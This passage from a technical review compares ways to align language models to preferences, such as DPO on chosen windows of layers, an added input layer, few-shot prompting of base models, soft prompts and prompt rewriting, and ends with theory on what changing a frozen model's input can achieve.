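The top-layer runs show signs of similar damage. Training the last layer of the 8B model gave an MT-Bench score of 5.67, and training the last three gave 6.32. Both are below the SFT model's scores of 6.99 on first turns and 6.43 on second turns, so training the top layers made the model worse at following instructions. Training the first layer at the same learning rate gave 7.37. A lower learning rate might have avoided this damage and narrowed the gap between the first and last layers.

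Zhu and colleagues also tested only the first three and last three of the 8B model's 32 layers. Their result is good evidence that the bottom layers beat the top layers under these settings, but not that they beat the 26 in between.

### A window moved through the layers

The first version of *Hierarchical Alignment*, from 2025, divided each model into thirds and concluded that training the top third was best for logical coherence. An audit later found a tokenization mismatch at the boundary between prompt and response in the older runs, and the current version excludes those runs from its main results.

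For the new runs, the experimenters added rank-16 LoRA adapters to the attention matrices in a window of consecutive layers and froze the rest of the model. They ran DPO for one pass over 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that records which of two assistant replies people preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested eight overlapping windows of nine layers in Qwen2.5-7B and eight of eleven layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Within each model, every window has the same number of trainable parameters. They trained each window three times with different random seeds.

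They compared the windows by DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts, which doesn't require generating responses. An untrained model scores $\ln 2\approx 0.6931$ because it is identical to its reference, so the drop below that value measures what a window has learned. The table gives each drop as a share of the drop from putting rank-16 additions in every layer, which brought the loss to 0.6742 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6546 in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer numbers start at zero.

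| Qwen2.5-7B layers | Loss | Share of all-layer improvement | Llama-3.1-8B layers | Loss | Share of all-layer improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.6919 | 7% | 0–10 | 0.6699 | 60% |
| 3–11 | 0.6894 | 20% | 3–13 | 0.6584 | 90% |
| 6–14 | 0.6846 | 45% | 6–16 | 0.6559 | 97% |
| 9–17 | 0.6799 | 70% | 9–19 | 0.6582 | 91% |
| 10–18 | 0.6769 | 85% | 11–21 | 0.6627 | 79% |
| 13–21 | 0.6753 | 94% | 14–24 | 0.6725 | 53% |
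| 16–24 | 0.6811 | 64% | 17–27 | 0.6822 | 28% |
| 19–27 | 0.6854 | 41% | 21–31 | 0.6817 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, training the first nine layers barely reduced the loss. It ended at 0.6919, which is 0.0012 below the starting value, and the 95% interval across the three seeds includes the starting value. The trained model ranked 53% of the held-out pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Training layers 13–21 instead reduced the loss to 0.6753, and the model ranked 62% of the pairs correctly.

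Based on the average margin between the two log-ratio terms in the loss at $\beta=0.1$, training at layers 0–8 raised the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 4% on a typical pair, while training at layers 13–21 raised them by about 50%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, training only the first eleven layers achieved 60% of the improvement from training all layers, about twice as much as training only the last eleven. The best window was layers 6–16, centred about a third of the way up, whereas Qwen's was centred more than 60% of the way up. Both windows are roughly in the middle of the network, but they are far enough apart that a developer who used one model's best window on the other would lose much of the benefit.

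The Llama result also removes part of the apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues, who tested the original layers only in Llama models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups used, training at the bottom of the model worked better than training at the top in both experiments. The results do conflict on Qwen2.5-7B, where the added input layer matched full DPO on two benchmarks, but LoRA additions in the first nine layers hardly lowered the loss.

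Another comparison held the number of trainable parameters fixed and changed only their distribution across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the concentrated version used rank 16 in each of the middle nine layers, for a total rank of 144. The control had the same total rank, with rank 5 in 24 layers and rank 6 in the other four. Both versions had 3.244 million trainable parameters. The concentrated version reached a loss of 0.6769 and the control 0.6856, so concentrating the parameters in the middle layers more than doubled the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, at 0.6627 against 0.6684, but its 95% interval also excludes zero.

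Training every layer at full rank involves about three times as many parameters as training one window. To compare the two, the experimenters chose the window nearest the centre of each model from those with losses close to the lowest, a rule they had fixed in advance. This gave layers 10–18 in Qwen and 9–19 in Llama. Training these windows gave losses 0.0028 and 0.0036 higher than training every layer, but the intervals for both differences include zero. Three seeds are too few to show that the two approaches are equally good. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training every layer was clearly better than training the middle third.

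### Lower loss without better responses

The tuned models then wrote responses to 1,000 prompts. Two judge models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, compared the responses in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. The scores below are net preferences, the share of prompts the first-named model won minus the share it lost. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Comparison | Difference in held-out loss | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
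|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layers 10–18 against all layers | +0.0028 | −0.043 | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layers 10–18 against the spread-out control | −0.0086* | +0.081* | +0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 9–19 against all layers | +0.0036 | −0.061* | −0.077* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 11–21 against the spread-out control | −0.0057* | −0.076* | −0.083* |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle third had a lower loss than the spread-out control, but both pairwise judges preferred the control's responses. AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, favored the middle third, with length-controlled win rates of 4.59% for the middle third and 3.52% for the control. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss and the pairwise judges agreed. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, 27 of the 28 measured differences had intervals that included zero.

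They also compared the chosen windows with all-layer training by hand, on 120 prompts per model. All-layer training did slightly better in both models, but the intervals again include zero. The three annotators didn't know which model had written which response, but the evidence is thin either way because they were the paper's own authors and read Chinese translations of English text.

DPO loss can fall without the responses improving. In an earlier run on Qwen3-8B, training all layers lowered the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6786, but neither pairwise judge reliably preferred the tuned model to the original. When the top third of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, the loss ended almost unchanged at 0.6929. A third judge, Qwen3-Max, rated that model 3.05 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for the middle-third model and 3.07 for the original. The top-third model probably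 scored well because training had barely changed it.

The finding that Qwen's first nine layers learned almost nothing is based only on loss. No published judge or human comparison includes responses from models trained on the lowest windows.

Another test suggests a larger role for the bottom layers. The experimenters took a model with LoRA additions in every layer and switched off the additions in one third of the layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the middle third raised the loss most, by 0.0157, but switching off the bottom third harmed the responses most. Qwen3-Max's overall score for the responses fell by 0.455 on the five-point scale with the bottom third off and by 0.030 with the middle third off, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. The larger drop may partly reflect breakage, because the three thirds were trained together and the upper additions may have come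 to depend on the lower ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the bottom third had no measurable effect on the loss, and the fall of 0.100 in the judge's score is uncertain.

### Safety training and steering

In related work that compares several depths, the middle mostly works best too, although the training isn't preference tuning. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models with SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals. In a 48-layer model, applying LoRA to the middle block of 16 layers gave a better result than applying it to an early or late block of the same size.

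They judged each block by the trade-off between safety and reasoning. For each block, they kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both the share of safe responses and accuracy on reasoning problems. Training an early block could therefore give poor results because the model didn't learn to refuse, or because it did but lost more reasoning accuracy. The second possibility fits the added input layer, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics by nearly ten points.

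*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) tests steering at different layers. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model runs, without training any weights. In Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 36, 28 and 32 layers, steering at layer 16 and its neighbours had the greatest effect on preference alignment. Layer 16 is roughly in the middle of each model, and in Qwen2.5-7B it also lies inside the window with the lowest DPO loss. However, a steering vector is far cruder than a trained layer because it stays the same whatever the text.

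In an earlier experiment, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) further fine-tuned models that had already been through safety training. Such fine-tuning tends to erode refusals, and the experiment tested which blocks of layers protected them when frozen. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing layers 6–12 preserved the safe behaviour, while freezing layers 0–5 or 13–31 did not and sometimes made matters worse. The protective layers fall inside the best DPO window for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the same layers may matter in both cases, but keeping an existing behaviour is a different problem from teaching a new one.

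### Why the results differ

The two DPO experiments differ in almost every setting that could matter.

| | Zhu and colleagues | *Hierarchical Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Every weight in one or three layers | LoRA on attention matrices in nine or eleven layers |
| Starting model | SFT model | Unadapted model, with no SFT stage first |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs |
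| Penalty weight $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Main measure | Judged win rate | Held-out DPO loss |

The penalty is ten times stronger in the second experiment. That alone can make an input-side change look weak, since the added layer lost most of its benefit at $\beta=0.1$. But the stronger penalty applied to every window, so it explains the early windows' poor results only if it limits them more than the others.

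A more likely reason, at least in part, is that the second experiment stopped early in training. Even training all layers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by less than 3%. At that stage, comparing windows mostly shows which layers learn fastest at first. The optimiser, AdamW, takes steps of broadly similar size for all parameters, so the loss falls fastest where the gradients are largest. In Qwen, the gradients peaked at layers 14–17. In Llama, they were high from the early layers to the middle and dropped after layer 21. Both patterns match how the windows ranked quite well. Qwen's first nine layers might have caught up with more steps or a higher learning rate, but the experiment used the same rate for every window.

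The trainable parts also differ greatly in size and kind. On Qwen2.5-7B, the added input layer has 222 million trainable parameters, while a nine-layer LoRA window has 3.2 million and leaves every MLP unchanged. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results with rank-1 LoRA. However, they applied it to the MLPs, and adding it to attention as well made little difference. They didn't test attention alone, so the early windows in *Hierarchical Alignment* may have lacked the more useful component.

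The starting model might matter because an input-side change works only through what the frozen layers already do. SFT had already trained the upper layers of Zhu and colleagues' models for conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Hierarchical Alignment*, seems not to have been trained to answer questions. Before tuning, it returned nothing for 67 of AlpacaEval's 805 requests and wrote more than 6,000 characters on average. Yet training the early layers worked better in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B, whose untuned answers were much stronger. If the lack of SFT were the main problem, we would expect the reverse.

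The choice of data could add to the effect of the choice of measure. Clear layout and a helpful tone raise a judged win rate, and a model can adopt both in nearly every response. The preferences in HH-RLHF pairs often seem to depend on something less uniform, since after all-layer training Qwen ranked only 59% of the pairs correctly and Llama 60%. A change to the early layers that improves the style of every answer could therefore raise a win rate a good deal and hardly affect the loss on such pairs. The obvious check, which no one has yet run, is to train the same windows of Qwen2.5-7B with full weights and with LoRA, choose the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each, and score every model on both measures.

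### Reach and context

If the advantage of intermediate layers is real, it may come from a trade-off, since an earlier change has more layers after it but a later change has more information to work with. Neither DPO experiment set out to test this hypothesis.

The first half follows from the residual connection. Let $F_k$ be what layer $k$ adds to the hidden state at some position, and suppose that training changes the contribution of layer $\ell$ by $\delta$. With the text held fixed, the hidden state after the last layer $L$ changes by

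$$\Delta h_L=\delta+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta F_k$$

Each $\Delta F_k$ is the response of a later, frozen layer to its altered input. In a 32-layer model, a change at the first layer has 31 such terms, and attention can also carry it to every later position. A change at the last layer has none, so it goes straight to the LM head and can affect later tokens only through the choice of the next one. That would explain the weak results Zhu and colleagues got from the top layers, although the high learning rate might also explain them.

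A layer's depth also affects what information it can use. Suppose people prefer responses that correct a false assumption in the question. The first layer receives little more than the identity and order of the words. Nothing in its input represents the assumption as false, so it can't single out the questions that need correcting. It can add a signal to every question that makes later layers more likely to correct mistakes they can already detect. A layer halfway up may receive a hidden state that already contains information that something is wrong. It can then act on those questions alone, and the layers above it can turn the change into a suitable answer.

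This trade-off would produce a curve that is worst at the two ends and best somewhere between, as the loss is in both models. It doesn't predict where the best point will be or explain why that point is so much higher in Qwen than in Llama. Larger gradients in the middle layers would produce the same curve, and the trade-off may or may not be what causes them. The strongest evidence against a serious lack of context at the bottom is still the Arena-Hard result for Llama-3.1-8B, where training one layer came within two points of full DPO.

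Comparing training on preferences about form with training on preferences about content should show whether low layers lack context or just learn slowly. An experimenter could build one set of pairs in which people prefer short answers or numbered lists, and another in which they prefer answers that catch a false assumption, then train low and middle windows of layers on each with separately chosen learning rates. If the low layers lack context, they should match the middle layers on the first set but do worse on the second. If they just learn slowly, a higher learning rate or longer training should close the gap on both.

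## Alignment by prompts and learned prompt vectors

Unlike training a layer, prompting changes no weights, so any aligned behaviour it produces must come from how the frozen layers already respond to the prompt. The most informative tests use base models, which are pretrained but have had no SFT or preference tuning.

### Fourteen example conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted a simple baseline for making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. They put 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's message. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before building any tests, and included no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request.

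They tested pretrained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of responses, each with one better response. A model's choice was the response with the higher value of $\log[P(a\mid q)/P(a)]$, which measures how much the query $q$ raises the probability of the response $a$. The prompt improved the models' choices, including on the pairs about harm, and it helped larger models more. The larger models had apparently generalized from the well-mannered assistant in the prompt to how such an assistant would treat a harmful request.

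The prompt also reduced toxic text, which became more common as models grew without it. It made small models worse at Python programming problems and the two largest better. Contractors compared models in about 6,000 head-to-head tests and seemed to prefer the full prompt to a version with one conversation. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of these tests because such models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format, so the tests don't measure the prompt's total effect.

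They then moved the prompt's effect into the weights, a procedure they called context distillation. With $p_0$ for the original model, $C$ for the prompt and $X$ for ordinary text, they trained a copy $p_\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big]$$

The copy learns to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original makes with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect. If $C$ is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model with $C$ in its context predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on $C$ only becomes more likely to produce lists like it.

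On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, and contractors preferred the prompted ones only about 53% of the time. Adding text to the original model's input can therefore produce much the same behaviour as changing its weights and adding no text. A prompt's success doesn't show which parts of a model ordinary tuning would have changed.

### Comparing token choices

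Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much a tuned model's word choices differ from its base model's. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base Llama-2-7B the request and the tuned model's answer so far, then recorded where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

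The token the tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mainly teaches a model which style to answer in.

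These percentages probably make the two models look more alike than they are in use. The base model was always continuing the tuned model's text. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or made up new questions. Even at 7.8%, a 250-token answer contains about 20 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to pick. The differences are also largest early in an answer, where one word can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

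The comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning either. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained with both SFT and preference tuning, and the tuned models in the other two pairs that Lin and colleagues examined, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, were trained with SFT only.

### Three styled examples

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the tuned style with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prefix before every request, made up of short instructions and three fixed question-and-answer examples. The example questions are about renewable energy, role-playing as a detective, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open with a friendly remark, use a numbered list where it suits the question, and end with a summary. In the torture example, the assistant refuses but sympathises with the user and suggests other ways to deal with the theft.

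They tested it on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 of them for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. All scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Average of six scores | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base, request in a template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| | Base, plainly written examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
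| | Base, examples retrieved for each request | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| | Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| | Base, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| | Tuned (SFT and human feedback) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| | Tuned (SFT) | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base, request in a template | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| | Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
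| | Tuned (SFT and human feedback) | 4.67 | 5.00 |

The style of the examples made a large difference. Plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's average by only 0.28, while URIAL's raised it by 1.43. Excluding safety, the prompted and tuned versions of this model scored 4.34 and 4.36, so nearly all of URIAL's shortfall was in safety. The eight-example version, which has a second safety example, closed most of that gap but slightly lowered the other five scores.

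URIAL beat the tuned Mistral-7B on every aspect, but that model had no preference tuning. Llama-2-70B-chat was preference-tuned, and the prompted base model scored slightly higher than it did. However, the graders were scoring clarity and engagement, which the examples in the prompt demonstrate directly. Lin and colleagues also found URIAL weak on coding and mathematics, and they don't recommend it as a replacement for tuning in every setting.

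### How far prompting falls short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a two-turn benchmark graded out of ten. It compared each prompted base model with the tuned version from the same developer.

| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | Tuned, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Tuned, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
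| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beats the tuned model on first turns only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On second turns the tuned model is always ahead, by almost four points for GPT-4. URIAL's weaker results on newer models may be due more to better tuning than to prompting, since developers' tuning improved a great deal between Llama 2 and Llama 3. We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from preference tuning, because developers often combine it with SFT on far more data than fits in a prompt.

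Some of the prompt's apparent effect came from how Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, and with these settings the base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling more randomly made the unprompted base model much worse, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. So tuning, among other things, makes good answers probable enough that random sampling still produces them. A developer can get part of that benefit from a base model by choosing the most probable token each time.

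Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of URIAL's prompt matter. Removing the written rules made little difference. When they removed the questions and kept only the three answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83, almost the same as its 6.95 with full URIAL. The model seems to need little more than a sample of the style. But when they paired the questions with answers to other kinds of question, so that even the style was wrong, the score fell to 3.73, below the 6.25 the model got with no examples.

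### Whether more examples close the gap

Zhao and colleagues added increasing numbers of examples to the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, whose context window has room for more than 200. They drew the examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions and answers. First-turn scores rose until there were between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, and fell slightly beyond 100.

Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81. URIAL closes about a third of the gap between the unprompted base model and the tuned one, and the searched prompt closes about three quarters. Some of that gain is probably specific to MT-Bench, since the researchers used MT-Bench scores to select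 the examples. On AlpacaEval 2, the same prompt raised the length-controlled win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those with no prompt. Two-turn examples helped, and the best arrangement of them raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71, a full point below the tuned model's.

Fine-tuning on the same SkillMix examples gave a fairer comparison, because the prompt and the training data contained the same information. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had nearly identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning scored higher on second turns for both models, even though it also used only single-turn data.

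The added input layer had a similar weakness on second turns, though only in Qwen2.5-7B. Changes at the input may make a model depend more on the format of the examples than changes throughout the weights, but a loss in one of four models is weak evidence for that.

### How a soft prompt works

To train a soft prompt, the experimenter chooses a number of positions $m$ and gives each a vector of the same dimension as the model's token embeddings. For a text with tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_L$, the frozen model then receives

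$$v_1,\;\ldots,\;v_m,\;E_{x_1},\;\ldots,\;E_{x_L}$$

The first $m$ vectors are trained, and $E_{x_i}$ is the ordinary embedding of token $x_i$. The trained vectors can start as the embeddings of a written instruction. The model produces a response, the experimenter computes a loss or reward, and the error signal passes back through the frozen layers to the $m$ vectors, the only parameters that change.

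The trained vectors influence the response only through attention. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each later token receives from the soft-prompt positions. Because no position can attend to later ones, the user's text can't alter the hidden states at the soft-prompt positions. Those states are therefore the same for every request, though the attention weights on them vary.

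A soft prompt has very few trainable parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, where each vector has 3,584 numbers, a soft prompt of 50 vectors would have 179,200 parameters, less than a thousandth of the 222 million in the added input layer. There are theoretical limits on what a soft prompt can make frozen layers do.

### Soft prompts trained on correct answers

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained input-only soft prompts on 7,500 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the training involved no human preferences.

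They paired each problem with two soft prompts that started from different written strategies, such as solving by algebra or splitting the problem into cases. Their method, IMAX, adds a small reward when a classifier can identify from a response which soft prompt was used. This helps keep the prompts from becoming copies of each other. The table gives the average percent accuracy over four responses per problem.

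| Model | Test | No prompt | Written strategies, untrained | Soft prompts, GRPO | Soft prompts, GRPO and IMAX | All weights, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 53.43 | 56.92 | 66.89 | 67.40 | 74.09 |
| | MATH-500 | 32.85 | 34.35 | 34.80 | 42.30 | 47.55 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GSM8K | 59.70 | 53.49 | 71.97 | 76.14 | 86.64 |
| | MATH-500 | 30.00 | 27.50 | 43.45 | 50.45 | 59.80 |
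| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 55.44 | 56.16 | 60.90 | 64.18 | 76.95 |
| | MATH-500 | 33.65 | 33.60 | 40.20 | 41.00 | 65.30 |

On the two smaller models, soft prompts with IMAX achieved 61% to 69% of the gain from training all the weights. On Qwen3-8B-Base, they achieved 41% of that gain on GSM8K and 23% on MATH-500. The written strategies did little for either base model and made the 4B one worse, so training the vectors mattered far more than the instructions they started from.

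The soft prompts look better when a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. By this measure, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 69.2% of MATH-500 problems whether Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts with IMAX or trained all the weights, while the unprompted model solved 52.0%. With a changed input, the frozen model could therefore solve as many problems as the fully trained one, but less consistently. Full training isn't a reliable baseline on every test, though, because on AMC, a set of competition problems, it cut the same model's four-attempt score from 54.13% to 16.76%.

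The results may not carry over to preference alignment. Correct answers are easy to check and often require a long chain of reasoning, while preferences often concern style, and three examples can already change a model's style a good deal. The soft prompts brought little improvement on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

### Preference vectors for individual users

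*Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains on preferences, but its vectors act at every layer. It aims to fit a model to many users without retraining the model for each one. Its method, Latent DPO, represents the desired kind of response to a prompt as a list of 32 numbers. An adapter turns the list into extra attention data, which every layer of the language model can use alongside the text.

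They first train the adapter together with an encoder that turns each response into a list of 32 numbers, using responses sampled from the SFT model. For each user, they then run DPO on a copy of the encoder, which consists of the language model's embedding layer and a few of its transformer layers (two were enough). This step does not require running the full language model. When the user sends a prompt, their personal encoder produces the 32 numbers and the adapter passes them on.

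The experiments compared Latent DPO with full DPO, DPO through rank-8 LoRA, and DPO through four trained vectors at every layer, a form of P-Tuning. The "users" were mostly synthetic, each wanting a particular sentiment, conversational intention or style of summary. On film-review continuations, Latent DPO raised the average win rate from 52.5% to 83.3%, and LoRA raised it from 52.4% to 80.8%. On summaries of online posts, Latent DPO raised it from 46.7% to 56.0%, and LoRA from 44.9% to 55.1%. For the summaries, Latent DPO needed about 42 hours of preparation shared across preferences, then 0.29 hours of training for each new preference, compared with 2.62 hours for LoRA and 3.07 for P-Tuning.

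In those experiments, the preparation also updated the language model's own weights for one of its two passes, so the model wasn't wholly frozen. A smaller test on Llama-3-8B kept every original weight frozen. It used four conversational intentions, and a classifier estimated the probability that each response expressed the one the user wanted. The average probability rose from 25% to 40% with Latent DPO and to 37.5% with LoRA. With Latent DPO, it rose from 21% to 55% for the user who wanted questions but only from 14% to 19% for the one who wanted promises or offers, and LoRA had the same difficulty.

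This is good evidence that vectors outside the weights can encode a simple preference. It is weaker evidence that input vectors alone can do so, because the adapter acts directly on every layer. An ordinary soft prompt enters only at the bottom, and the frozen layers determine what later layers receive from it. An input-only soft prompt trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, in front of one of Zhu and colleagues' SFT models, would be a much closer comparison to the added input layer. Comparing their scores would show how much of that layer's success depends on changing each token's vector separately.

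### Automatic prompt rewriting

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewords the user's request and needs no access to the target model's internals. According to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, BPO's developers had ChatGPT generate pairs of weaker and stronger prompts, then trained a separate model to turn weaker prompts into stronger ones. That model rewrites each request before the target model answers it. *Align-Pro* (2025) also fine-tunes a prompt rewriter and keeps the target model frozen.

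*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to rewritten prompts with its answers to the originals. The average gain, measured as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, was about 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's text-bison, equivalent to winning about 60% and losing 40% with no ties. It was more than 10 points for several other models, including GPT-4. Llama-2-13B-chat with rewritten prompts also beat the much larger Llama-2-70B-chat with the original ones. A survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), reports that BPO outperformed both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, whether used alone or with them.

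A rewritten prompt may win partly because it calls for a fuller answer, even if the model's willingness to serve the user hasn't changed. If a user types "tips for sleeping better" and the rewriter turns this into a request for detailed, practical advice with reasons, the answer will probably be longer and fuller, and model judges tend to rate such answers higher. BPO also stores what it has learned about good prompts in the rewriter's weights, so the method relies partly on a second network.

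The models in these tests, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-chat, had already been tuned to follow instructions. BPO's win rates are therefore weak evidence about where alignment comes from, because a better prompt could have just made fuller use of behaviour learned in that tuning. URIAL's results on base models are stronger evidence, because those models had undergone neither SFT nor preference tuning. They show that, with a suitable prompt, a model that has only been pretrained can answer in an assistant's style and refuse some harmful requests.

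Even that inference is weaker for newer base models. Their pretraining data probably includes many conversations with tuned assistants, copied from the web, so some of the behavior a prompt elicits may come from another model's preference tuning. The added input layer is an intermediate case, because the frozen layers above it had undergone SFT but not preference tuning.

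## What a changed input can make frozen layers do

Prompts, soft prompts and the added input layer all depend on layers that training leaves alone. Let $f$ stand for those frozen layers together with the LM head, and let $T$ stand for whatever changes the input. If $x$ is the prompt plus the response so far, the tuned system's next-token probabilities are

$$\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)=f(T(x))$$

Training $T$ can therefore yield only outputs that $f$ already produces for some input. If no sequence of vectors makes the frozen layers assign high probability to a refusal, no change to the input will make the model refuse.

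"Some input" covers much more than text, because $T$ can pass on vectors that match no row of the token embedding table. The frozen layers may respond to these vectors in ways that no written prompt would cause. A behaviour may therefore be reachable even if no one has found a prompt that produces it.

How much $T$ can compute also matters. If $T$ were a second language model, it could work out the preferred next token by itself and pass on a vector that makes $f$ produce that token, so the frozen layers would contribute very little. A small $T$ has to rely on what the frozen layers already do. The added input layer is much closer to a small $T$ than to a second language model, although it is far larger than a typical soft prompt.

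### One change for every prompt

Even if the frozen layers can produce the preferred response to every prompt, training still has to find a single $T$ that works for all of them. Take the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, and let $v$ be a small change to the input vectors. To first order, the log-odds for prompt $x$ shift by

$$\Delta(x)\approx g(x)\cdot v$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the input vectors at that prompt.

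Suppose that $v$ has two components, that prompts A and B each need a shift of 2, and that the gradient is $(1,0)$ at A and $(-1,0)$ at B. A shared change $(v_1,v_2)$ shifts A by $v_1$ and B by $-v_1$, so any gain on one prompt is an equal loss on the other. A prompt-dependent map can use $(2,0)$ for A and $(-2,0)$ for B, which shifts both by 2.

A soft prompt resembles the shared change because its trained vectors are the same for every request, but it has many thousands of trainable numbers instead of two. To first order, a shared change can produce the required shifts for many prompts at once if their gradients are linearly independent. Conflicts arise only when some gradients are linear combinations of others and the required shifts don't combine in the same way.

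The added input layer can behave like the prompt-dependent map if one layer of processing is enough to tell A from B. A new token embedding table falls somewhere between the two. It changes A and B differently if they contain different words, but it gives a word they share the same new vector in both.

This approximation fails for large changes, and a shift of 2 may already be large. Suppose the exact shifts are $v_1+v_2^2$ at A and $-v_1+v_2^2$ at B. The gradients at $v=0$ are still $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, yet the shared change $(0,\sqrt{2})$ shifts both prompts by 2. Opposed gradients show that a shared change will do badly at first, when training makes small steps. Proving that no soft prompt could work requires an argument that holds for changes of any size.

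### A transformer that a prompt can turn into anything

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved both a universality theorem and limits on what prompt tuning can do. The theorem covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and are Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For any allowed error, there is a single frozen transformer that can approximate every such function to within that error, given the right soft prompt for each.

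This transformer works with inputs and outputs rounded to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. The prompt selects which function the network applies. For example, if the input and output are each one number rounded to ten possible values, a function is a list of ten outputs, one for each input. A prompt of ten numbers can contain the whole list, and the frozen network only has to look up the entry for the given input.

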